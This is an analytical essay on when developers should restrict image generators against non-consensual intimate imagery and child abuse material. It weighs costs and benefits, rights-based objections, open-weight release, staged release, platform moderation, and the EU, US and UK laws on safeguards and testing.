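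The average benefit of a release can be very different from what a typical user gains. If one user in 100 gains 1,000 times as much as each of the others, the average is about 11 times the typical gain. A few film-makers or medical illustrators could therefore add more to the total benefit than a large number of hobbyists.

### When should a developer restrict the model itself?

Anderljung and Hazell divide misuse into a "Misuse Chain" of three stages: someone obtains the ability to cause harm, the misuse causes harm, and others respond. They generally prefer to act at the later stages. Removing a fake nude from social media or prosecuting its maker affects few people other than the abuser, whereas restricting the model affects everyone who uses it.

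Both the original paper and its journal version, *Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025), support restricting a model when later measures are not effective enough, when the harm is large, and when the restriction can be well targeted. The more of these conditions hold, the stronger the case. For a program such as DeepNude, which existed to undress people in photographs, even a blunt restriction is fine because there is hardly any good use to protect.

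Anderljung and Hazell expected prompt filters on general image generators to miss indirect descriptions of violence, to block innocent phrases such as "breast stroke", and to produce "many more false positives than true positives". Their evidence was a handful of examples, including DALL-E 2's refusal to draw Joe Biden in a funny hat. Their prediction about false positives is sound for a service where prohibited requests are rare, but not for one where they make up most of the traffic.

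Anderljung and Hazell put more hope in measures that help at the later stages of misuse. An operator can add an invisible watermark to each picture so that social media platforms can recognise it as AI-made. A developer can build a different fingerprint into each copy of a model's weights, which lets investigators trace a picture to the person who received that copy. Developers can also train a classifier to recognise the output of particular models, including open ones, and keep it on a server so that abusers can't easily test ways to evade it. Anderljung and Hazell want developers to release image generators widely only once safeguards such as these are ready.

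Labeling and detecting generated images works better against deception than against sexual abuse. A label on a fake photograph of a politician undoes much of the harm, but a fake nude can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows it is fake. Detection still helps platforms remove such pictures, if they look for them.

Open release weakens the measures further. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that people can run an open-weight model without the watermarking software and can remove labels built into the weights. Individual fingerprints also require a separate copy for each user, but a public download gives everyone the same file.

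Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) clearly meets the first two conditions for restricting a model, because the harm is severe and a picture passed around a school in private messages may never reach a moderator. The third condition is easier to meet on a hosted service, where the operator can single out users who keep asking for prohibited pictures. The developer of an open-weight model can only restrict the model for everyone.

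In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell mention keeping a model closed as one way for a company to protect its safeguards against pornographic deepfakes. They add that governments may wish to require this for systems whose risks are serious enough, but they don't say whether image generators qualify.

### What does the sum leave out?

Comparing total benefits with total harms leaves out who receives them. A driver accepts some danger because the car is useful to them, but a woman whose colleague makes a fake nude of her may never have used an image generator, and nobody asked for her consent.

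A hosted service can give people like her some say. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* explains that in March 2025 OpenAI created an opt-out list for people who don't want its image generator to depict them. The company preferred this to deciding for itself who counts as a public figure. A short, sceptical commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) observed that politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know that they could.

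An opt-out list puts the burden on the people at risk, most of whom don't expect to become targets. It also can't bind anyone with a private copy of an open-weight model.

The harm also falls on far fewer people than the benefit. If h is 200 times b, then with the hard-to-remove safeguard in the table, the 980,000 remaining benign users gain 980,000b in total, and the 4,000 remaining misusers cause harm worth 800,000b. The release passes, but if each misuser has one victim, 4,000 people bear all the harm so that nearly a million others can each gain a little.

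In principle, the people who gain could compensate those who lose. That would take about 82% of the total benefit, and a free download provides no way to collect it. The release would also stop being justified if harm to victims counted for just a quarter more than benefit to users, because the harm would then come to 1,000,000b and exceed the benefit. The harm also falls unevenly across the population, since almost all the targets in the Hugging Face decoy study were women.

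Finally, the sum assumes that the developer knows the values in advance. A developer who turns out to be wrong can withdraw a hosted model but not published weights. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of doing 1 unit of net good a month and a 10% chance of doing 10 units of net harm a month. If an operator discovers the harm and withdraws the model after one month, the expected result over two years is

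0.9 × 24 − 0.1 × 10 = 20.6

If the developer has published the weights and people keep using them, it is

0.9 × 24 − 0.1 × 240 = −2.4

The example exaggerates the difference, because it gives the open version no extra benefits and assumes that the hosted operator reacts quickly. But it shows why a developer should demand stronger evidence of safety before an open release than before a hosted one. Tse and colleagues reach the same conclusion for the most capable general-purpose models, noting that a developer can open a closed model later but can't undo an open release. Their framework is more persuasive on this point because Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models, helped write it.

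### Did the 2022 releases fail the test?

In their 2022 essay on DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, Casper and colleagues proposed that developers set out all possible costs and benefits of a model and argue that the benefits are greater. They concluded that both releases "fail this basic cost/benefit test". The only benefit they found convincing was entertainment, which did not seem to them to make up for the devastation that a sexual deepfake can cause. They included DALL-E 2 in this judgment because it had shown other developers what to copy.

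One reader replied that someone in the 1910s could have dismissed film in the same way, as mere entertainment that would spread propaganda. The reader added that people spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on entertainment, so it clearly has value. Another reader suggested that image generators could improve teaching and scientific explanation.

The essay answered that film had obvious educational uses from the start and that image generators were unlikely to become as valuable. It supported generating scientific illustrations, but suggested that a narrower model trained on far fewer pictures could do that with much less risk.

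The discussion also showed that neither side knew enough about the size of the harm to give values for m and h. The first reader asked whether the authors meant 100 victims a year. They cited a study that had found about 15,000 deepfakes online in 2019, but that figure was from before either model existed and was not a count of victims.

Casper's later work is more favourable to open models. In their 2026 paper on open-weight risk management, Casper and colleagues write that these models are valuable because no one controls them centrally, which allows more research and spreads power more widely. Their example is DeepSeek R1, an open-weight language model that let independent researchers study the safety of a system close to the most advanced. Casper also gave a talk titled *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models: Wonderful, Terrible & Inevitable*.

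Kamachee and colleagues, including Casper and Yew from the 2022 essay, call open-weight models a key driver of AI-made non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, but add that this "does not imply open-weight models are net harmful".

This is partly a change of subject, because the 2022 essay was about two image generators and the later statements are about open-weight models of every kind. Independent research on a language model doesn't justify releasing an image generator carelessly. The essay also praised the democratisation of machine-learning research and did not oppose all public releases.

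Still, some benefits that the essay overlooked do apply to image generators. Tse and colleagues group the benefits of open weights into outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption and the spread of power. With an open-weight model, a clinic can work on patients' pictures without sending them to an outside company, and a developer in a small country can adapt the model to local needs. Open weights also help research on safeguards. The experiments on concept removal and resistance to fine-tuning described earlier required access to the weights of Stable Diffusion.

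Kamachee and colleagues also think open models are probably inevitable, so they concentrate on making releases safer without prohibiting them. They still hold that a developer who publishes a capable video model without adequate safeguards foreseeably contributes to harm it could have reduced, so they have not become more forgiving of releases like the one in 2022. The earlier and later work therefore differ mostly on whether openness is worth having, and much less on whether Stability AI did enough.

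### May anyone trade abuse against convenience?

A more basic objection is that, with enough users, the sum can justify any harm to one person. If h is 10,000 times b, for example, one person's ordeal counts for less than an enjoyable evening for 10,001 strangers.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician at a television station who is trapped under equipment that keeps giving him painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks we should free him at once, however many viewers there are, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable to what he suffers. On this view, everyone has a right not to become the subject of sexual images without consent, and other people's convenience is the wrong kind of reason to override that right, no matter how many people benefit.

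The usual reply is that every general-purpose tool is sometimes abused. In the discussion of the 2022 essay, one reader pointed out that people use cameras for voyeurism, yet society doesn't restrict cameras. Another noted that Photoshop can produce fake pornography and fake money, and argued for laws against harmful uses instead of limits on the technology. If a right prohibited every tool that would foreseeably harm someone, it would prohibit most of what modern life relies on.

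One of the essay's authors argued that, even if entertainment did outweigh sex crimes in a utilitarian sum, nobody could defend that position in real politics. The reader who raised cameras replied that how an argument looks to the public is separate from whether it is right.

But the comparison with cameras is incomplete, because the developer of an image generator can filter training data and test how easily people can undo the effect, while a camera maker has no obvious way to prevent voyeurism without making cameras worse for everyone. A user of an image generator also needs only a photograph from the internet and doesn't have to get a camera near the victim, as a voyeur does.

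Scanlon's case also differs from a release because the technician is a known person who is certain to suffer, whereas a developer imposes a small risk on a very large number of people. Most of us accept that others may impose small risks on us if they take reasonable care.

The most plausible rights-based position therefore requires developers to take care. A developer may release a tool that some people will abuse, but it may not skip a precaution merely to save its users some inconvenience. It may still decline a precaution that would impose a serious burden, such as one that stopped doctors from illustrating breast cancer. In practice, this position leads to the same conclusion about most safeguards as adding up the benefits and harms. The two approaches can differ when a safeguard would protect a few victims but inconvenience millions, because the total inconvenience may outweigh the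 protection, while the rights-based view still requires the safeguard.

### Who should make the judgement?

Emad Mostaque of Stability AI thought the public should control these models. Parmy Olson's column in the Taipei Times (2022) quotes him as saying that "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto" should not. He guessed that 99% of users would have good intentions. That is close to the share in the worked example, where the safeguard was worth having once a misuser did more than 3.3 times as much harm as a benign user gained, so his figure does not show that safeguards are unnecessary.

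He also told Olson that fake images were bound to spread and that people would learn not to believe what they saw. People may learn to doubt political fakes, but knowing that a nude is fake does little to help the person it depicts.

Mostaque had a stronger argument about access. In his interview with Smith in January 2023, he criticised OpenAI for shutting out whole countries, including Ukraine. He said that if OpenAI had been the only provider of an image model, a country under attack would have had no access to such tools. OpenAI replied that conditions in some countries made access difficult and that it was working to reach more of them. Mostaque's argument supports letting people download a model, but it has little bearing on which images to leave out of the training data. A model trained without pornography would be just as useful to an illustrator in Kyiv who doesn't need to draw nudes.

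Mostaque accepted this limit himself when Stability AI filtered adult images out of the training data for version 2.0.

Olson agreed that a few large companies should not be the only gatekeepers, but she objected to calling the release democratic because, she wrote, democracy depends on governance and there was little sign of any oversight. Mostaque told her that several thousand developers and supporters had discussed on Discord when it would be safe to release the model. This group was much wider than a company's management, but people who join a forum about an image generator mostly want to use it, and those who might appear in generated images without their consent had no comparable forum.

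OpenAI used similar language in 2025 when it cut back on blanket refusals. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, by its head of model behaviour, states that AI company employees "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. It argues that developers easily imagine the worst misuse of a feature but overlook small everyday pleasures and the good uses that refusals prevent. In the worked example's terms, they overestimate h and underestimate b and c.

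The article's examples support accepting some misuse where the likely harm is mild. OpenAI's model had been refusing to make a person in a picture look heavier, which implied that being heavy was offensive. A complete ban on swastikas would have blocked history lessons along with propaganda. But the company chose stricter protection for anything involving people under 18.

OpenAI could also be more lenient because it kept control of the model. It checks the request, any uploaded picture and the finished image on its own server, and it can tighten a rule that proves too loose. Its head of model behaviour presents such corrections as a normal part of the process. The developer of an open-weight model can fully agree with the article about the value of creative freedom and still need stricter safeguards at release, because it can't correct a mistake in the copies that people already have.

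### Why demand near-zero for child abuse images?

Many people who tolerate some misuse involving adult nudity, violence or political satire want almost none involving CSAM, partly because CSAM has no legitimate use to weigh against the harm. The only drawback of a safeguard against it is that it may mistakenly block harmless pictures, such as family photographs and medical images.

For sexual pictures of adults, by contrast, Kamachee and colleagues accept that consenting adults may have ethical uses, and note that some countries would probably protect consensual "nudified" pictures as free expression. They also point out that a model needs the same or very similar abilities to make consensual and abusive pictures. A safeguard that removes those abilities therefore prevents legitimate uses too.

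A nude image of an adult can be lawful art or abuse depending on whether the person consented, and a filter can't detect consent from the image. A child can't consent, so a sexual image of a child is prohibited whatever the circumstances. Filters therefore don't need information from outside the picture to block these images, though they still make mistakes about age.

People will also accept more inconvenience to prevent a more severe harm. Suppose a service has a million benign users and 1,000 people who want CSAM. A stricter safeguard stops 99% of those 1,000 instead of 95%, but drives away 10% of benign users instead of 2%. It stops 40 more offenders and loses 80,000 more benign users, so it is worthwhile only if h is more than 2,000 times b. Many people would accept that ratio for child abuse, but hardly anyone would for an insulting cartoon of a politician. People who hold the rights-based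 view don't need this calculation, because the benign users lose mostly convenience.

Even some advocates of openness treat CSAM as an exception. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, has named it as the one clear case in which closed models are safer. Casper and colleagues support her view, reporting that modified open-weight image models have become the most common means of making synthetic CSAM. Kamachee and colleagues, including Biderman, describe much the same pattern for NCII of adults, so the exception may need to be wider. A closed model is also safer only if its operator tries to prevent abuse, which Grok's operator did not do in January 2026.

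Filters can hardly keep misuse of an open-weight model near zero, because the people who most need to be stopped are willing to remove them. A developer that takes the demand for near-zero misuse seriously has to give up something honest users want. It can leave sexual content out of the training data, as Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion 2.0, and accept that determined offenders may train it back in, or it can keep the model on a server instead of releasing the weights.

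## What safeguards do developers, platforms and laws require in practice?

Since 2 December 2026, EU law has prohibited companies from marketing an image generator that can readily make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) or child sexual abuse material (CSAM) unless it has adequate safeguards. The law doesn't specify how well those safeguards must work, and it is unclear how far it applies to model weights that people download and run themselves. In most other places, protection still depends largely on which safeguards developers and platforms choose to build and enforce.

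### What developers say they did

Kamachee and colleagues looked for five kinds of measure against NCII in the technical reports and licences of ten popular open video models. The table shows the number of models whose documents discussed each measure.

| Measure | At least a paragraph | Less than a paragraph | No mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening the training data | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Changing the weights after training | 1 | 0 | 9 |
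| Testing for explicit content | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Mentioning NCII in the licence | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Developers mention licence terms more often than any other measure, but these terms do the least to stop a private user. Stable Video Diffusion's licence devotes at least a paragraph to non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), yet the model accounted for 46% of search hits on explicit Reddit forums, compared with 24% on ordinary ones.

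Only Cosmos, Nvidia's model family for robots and other physical machines, came with a full paragraph on safeguards added after training. The reports and licences for LTX-Video and SeedVR2 mention none of the five measures.

A developer may have done more than it reported. Kamachee and colleagues read only documents in English, and some of the developers work mainly in other languages. The researchers wrote to all ten developers, but only the makers of CogVideoX replied. Their brief reply said they had filtered some explicit data and tested the model, but not how much data they had filtered. Companies have a reason to stay silent, because describing their safeguards gives critics something to fault.

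Black Forest Labs gives a fuller account of its safeguards for FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], an open-weight image editor from 2025. According to the model card, the company screened explicit pictures out of the training data and fine-tuned the model to suppress abusive uses. Outside testers then tried to get prohibited pictures with prompts and uploaded photographs. The company reports that it approved the release after a final test in which the model resisted such attempts better than similar open models. The card gives no success rates, so readers can't tell how much better, and tests of this kind don't show how the model behaves after others fine-tune it.

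The technical report for Alibaba's Qwen-Image mentions a filter for sexual and violent pictures in the training data. Alibaba released the model under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that doesn't limit what people make with it. Black Forest Labs' licences at least require businesses to keep filtering.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can give outsiders access to a model gradually and fix problems along the way. Kamachee and colleagues describe a sequence that starts with letting people send prompts to the model on the developer's own server. The developer can see from the logs what share of requests are prohibited, which wordings get past the filters and which harmless requests get blocked, but not how the model behaves once somebody retrains it.

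The developer can find out whether fine-tuning weakens a safeguard by letting customers fine-tune the model on its server. It can see the pictures they use for training and run the same test prompts before and after each job. If teaching the model a new painting style brings back explicit pictures, as happened in experiments on older models, the developer can strengthen the safeguard before going further.

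Next, the developer can release some of the model's layers and keep the rest on its server, so that generating each picture requires both the user's computer and the server. Researchers can then study the released weights, and the developer can still cut off anyone who abuses the model. Once the developer publishes the remaining layers, it can see only what people choose to share.

A trial period without observed misuse is weak evidence that a full release will be safe. Some offenders already avoid hosted models, so the people most likely to abuse the weights may wait for the full release. A trial can also miss rare events. If a developer watches 1,000 independent fine-tuning jobs and none restores a prohibited ability, the true rate could plausibly be 0.3%. At that rate, about 30 of the next 10,000 people to fine-tune the model would restore the ability, and if one of them shared the result,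 everyone else could use it. The number could be higher, because some of those people would be trying to restore the ability.

The developer also has to keep the weights from leaking in the meantime, as Stable Diffusion's did in 2022. Giving testers access through a server avoids that risk, because they never receive the file.

Running a public server costs money, and Kamachee and colleagues warn that a law requiring staged releases would be harder on academics and small developers than on large companies. But some of the ten video models come from Alibaba and Nvidia, which could afford such a server.

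### Platform rules and enforcement

After a model is released, sharing platforms decide how easily people can find versions that others have altered for abuse. In May 2025, Civitai banned models of real people after new regulations and pressure from payment processors. Payment companies can effectively pressure a site that needs card payments, but they can also use that pressure against lawful adult material.

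When users moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, the site's policy already prohibited sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. Hugging Face was slow to enforce it. Kamachee and colleagues report that the site has hosted models for making sexual images of celebrities, some of whom were minors in the source pictures. Some of these models stayed online even after the company began removing them.

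In 2023 the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, reported that GitHub was hosting code for making sexual deepfakes, including a project that linked to a major website for such videos.

A platform doesn't have to examine every language model to find the tools that undress people. Hugging Face hosts more than 2.9 million models and 1.5 million Spaces, according to Bouchaud and Semenzin, and a single reviewer spending one minute on each model would need about 24 working years. Hawkins and colleagues had earlier counted about 50,000 text-to-image models on the site, which the same reviewer could get through in about five months. That number has probably grown since, and a minute is not long to review a model.

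Many of those tools are easy to find. Bouchaud and Semenzin found some by searching Hugging Face for Spaces tagged as explicit. They also found posts that ranked undressing services by cost and by how well each preserved the victim's face. In January 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for common code words for abusive material and found more than 26,000 models. A suggestive name doesn't prove that a model is abusive, but moderators can use it to decide which models to check first.

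### What the EU ban covers

The ban is part of a package of amendments to the EU's AI Act that otherwise mostly simplified or postponed existing duties. The European Parliament voted for the package on 16 June by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions (*Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The package entered into force on 27 July. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the ban and bypassed the Act's own procedure for reviewing prohibited practices.

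The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the adopted wording, which prohibits systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A second clause prohibits systems that make CSAM.

A provider, meaning the company or person who supplies the system, breaks the ban if making such material is the system's purpose. The provider of a general-purpose image generator breaks it only if all of these are true:

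- The prohibited material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of how the system works.
- Users can get that result without "significant technical modification".
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The word "reproducible" presumably excludes a one-off result, but the law doesn't specify a success rate. If 1% of attempts succeed, a lawyer could argue that the result is rare, or that it is reproducible because anyone could get it within a few hours of repeated attempts.

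The explanatory recitals in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrow the ban on NCII to exclude cartoons, invented adults and realistic pictures that keep the intimate parts covered. The last exception matters for cases like Grok's, where many users asked for revealing outfits rather than nudity. A fake picture of a colleague in an ordinary bikini falls outside the ban, even if she finds it humiliating.

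Under the recitals, a company may also offer a tool for making intimate pictures of real people if it reliably collects their consent and can demonstrate it. A website could do this by checking each person's identity, but the developer of a downloaded model can't enforce such checks once the user controls the software.

The EU's ban on AI nudification apps probably does not apply to private individuals who use them, although Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, and Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, both write that it applies to users. The new text prohibits use by a "deployer", and the AI Act's definition of that word, which the amendments did not change, excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes.

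A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate is more likely to face criminal law than the AI Act. A 2024 EU directive, which Bouchaud and Semenzin describe, requires member states to punish people who create sexually explicit fakes and make them available to the public. The directive doesn't cover people who keep the fakes to themselves.

### Does the ban reach open weights?

Alexandersson, who writes for the Swedish digital-rights site Femte juli, points out that the AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software does not cover prohibited systems. But the ban applies to "AI systems", and Alexandersson thinks it is not obvious that distributing weights alone counts as distributing a system. Weights produce no pictures until software runs them. Most developers, though, publish weights together with code that turns a prompt into a picture, and that package looks much more like a system.

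Someone who alters a lawful open model to undress people in images and offers the result as a finished tool may also be a provider under the AI Act. A hobbyist who shares an add-on for free could still fall outside that definition, because the Act treats something as placed on the market only if it is supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

The recitals list safeguards that a provider could use. The table shows what happens to each when a user runs a private copy.

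| Safeguard named in the recitals | On a private copy |
|---|---|
| Cleaning the training data | Remains until someone fine-tunes the ability back in |
| Training the model to refuse | Remains, but fine-tuning can undo it |
| Prompt guardrails, output controls and content filters | The user can switch them off |
| Usage restrictions | Hard to enforce against a private user |
| Detecting abuse | The developer receives no information |
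| Acting on reports | Possible only for copies and variants on public platforms |

According to the European Union, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of prohibited material. That judgement must consider foreseeable ways to bypass them without significant technical modification. Switching off a filter is hardly a significant modification, so an open release that relies only on a removable filter seems inadequate.

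Fine-tuning is a harder case. It can take less than an hour on a rented processor, but the person has to collect pictures and learn the method, whereas installing an add-on that somebody else has trained takes minutes. Almost any open model that draws people well could break the ban if regulators decide that installing an add-on is not a significant modification. But if they decide that every kind of fine-tuning is significant, a developer could ignore one of the main routes to abuse. The Commission has drafted guidelines on the ban, and Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the public can comment on them until 8 January 2027.

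The law requires less of open developers after release. When people get around a safeguard, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the system and for how the provider released it. The recitals mention open-source releases as an example. An operator might have to tighten a filter the same day, while an open developer might only have to publish a safer version and ask platforms to remove abusive variants. This is realistic, but it could reward a company for giving up control. Regulators can avoid that by requiring more before release from developers who won't be able to correct mistakes later.

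### Enforcement in the EU

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A start-up with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €140,000.

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcing, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). The Commission supervises AI systems that form part of very large online platforms, which should include Grok on X. A small company that builds a website around another developer's open model would normally answer to a national authority.

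On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how nudification apps reach users through their services, Stanciuc reports. Hugging Face and Civitai were not among those asked.

Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the ban on AI "nudification", said "we are stopping it at source". A day later, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still available in the EU. One day is too soon to judge enforcement, but closing the websites would not remove the open models behind them from other people's computers.

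### American and British law

Under Arkansas's Act 827, enacted in April 2025, the state's attorney general can sue the provider or developer of image-generation technology used to make a deepfake if the technology lacked "reasonable safeguards". The clause, which Kamachee and colleagues quote, refers to technology and developers, not finished systems, so a developer who publishes only weights would find it harder to argue that the law doesn't apply. It leaves open whether a safeguard that anyone can remove is reasonable.

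The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, online platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This helps people who find fakes of themselves online, but the Act requires nothing from the developers of image generators.

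The UK has gone further in penalising the people who make the images. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody shares it. In December 2025 the government said it would also ban nudification tools. Its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced that year, proposed an offence of possessing, making or supplying tools made or adapted to produce CSAM. This offence would clearly cover an add-on trained on abuse images, but not a general-purpose image generator that some people misuse.

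Safeguards and laws can reinforce one another. A developer's safeguard may stop a casual user, and the threat of prosecution may deter someone who could get past it. When both fail, a law requiring the images to be removed limits the damage.

### Testing for images that nobody may make

A developer needs test results to show that a safeguard "demonstrably" works. Testing is a serious problem for CSAM, because a test that gets past the safeguard produces an illegal image. Apart from narrow defences, criminal laws generally prohibit making or possessing such material, even to prevent abuse.

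The EU ban makes an exception where national law recognises a "without right" defence, meaning that the person had a legitimate reason to act. The EU's examples are police investigations and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. But the exception doesn't create a defence where a member state has none, so a developer's test could be lawful in one country and a crime in another. MLex's *EU lawmakers broaden definition of child sexual abuse crimes* reports a provisional agreement to extend EU criminal offences to AI-generated abuse material.

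In November 2025 the UK government proposed a more direct solution, which would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test models for this ability. Authorised testers would know in advance that they were safe from prosecution, and the government could set conditions for how they store and destroy what they generate. The scheme would suit large companies and established charities better than independent researchers, who may struggle to get approval.

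Developers without permission have to test indirectly. They can use a harmless stand-in, as Creţu and colleagues did with a child wearing glasses. They can also check separately whether a model draws nude adults and whether it draws children, since a model that does both can probably combine them. They can test a prompt filter on prohibited text without running the generator, or ask an organisation that lawfully holds abuse images to test the output filter.

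Even with these methods, a developer can only estimate from stand-ins how often the generator would draw the prohibited subject. The developer can measure how often prohibited text passes the prompt filter, and can get help measuring how often the output filter misses abuse images.

The legal obstacle to testing for CSAM doesn't apply to NCII of adults, which a developer can test for using photographs of consenting volunteers or AI-generated people, as Bouchaud and Semenzin did. So that obstacle doesn't explain why nine of the ten video models came with no account of testing for explicit content.

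### What could "reasonable" mean for each safeguard?

Including a removable filter takes little work, so a developer has little excuse for leaving it out. Reasonable care could mean switching the filter on by default, checking uploaded photographs as well as prompts and finished pictures, and publishing what the filter covers and how often it wrongly blocks or allows content. Even if these precautions are necessary, they may not be enough.

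The same filter might be enough on a website, where visitors can't switch it off. A regulator could therefore accept a filter on a website built around an open model but reject it as the only safeguard on the downloadable model. Nearly all the Spaces that Bouchaud and Semenzin audited showed no sign of even a filter in their code.

Filtering the training data is easier to defend as an adequate safeguard for a downloadable model, because users have to retrain the model to get around it. Developers who rely on filtering should have to show how much prohibited material it missed, and how much time and money it takes to restore the model's ability to generate such material. If a beginner can restore it in an hour, a mention of "data cleaning" in a technical report shouldn't be accepted as evidence of an adequate safeguard.

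The main argument against requiring filtered training data is that filtering also prevents lawful uses. The EU's recitals state that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to make images, and they explicitly exempt nudes of people who don't exist. A law requiring every developer to remove all nudity from its training data would go well beyond the EU's ban.

Developers of models that edit photographs could be asked only to train the editing function not to undress people, since the uploaded picture supplies the victim's likeness. The model could still draw invented nudes, so artists would lose much less. Someone could still teach the model a real person's face through personalisation, so this safeguard would mainly stop people who want a fake nude from a single upload. It is still worth having because most nudification apps work that way.

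None of this changes the models that people already have. Stability AI released the first Stable Diffusion more than four years before the EU ban took effect, and a regulator would now struggle to make the company do anything useful about those copies. A regulator could require more of a business that builds a new app on that model, because the business is supplying a new system and can add filters on its own server.
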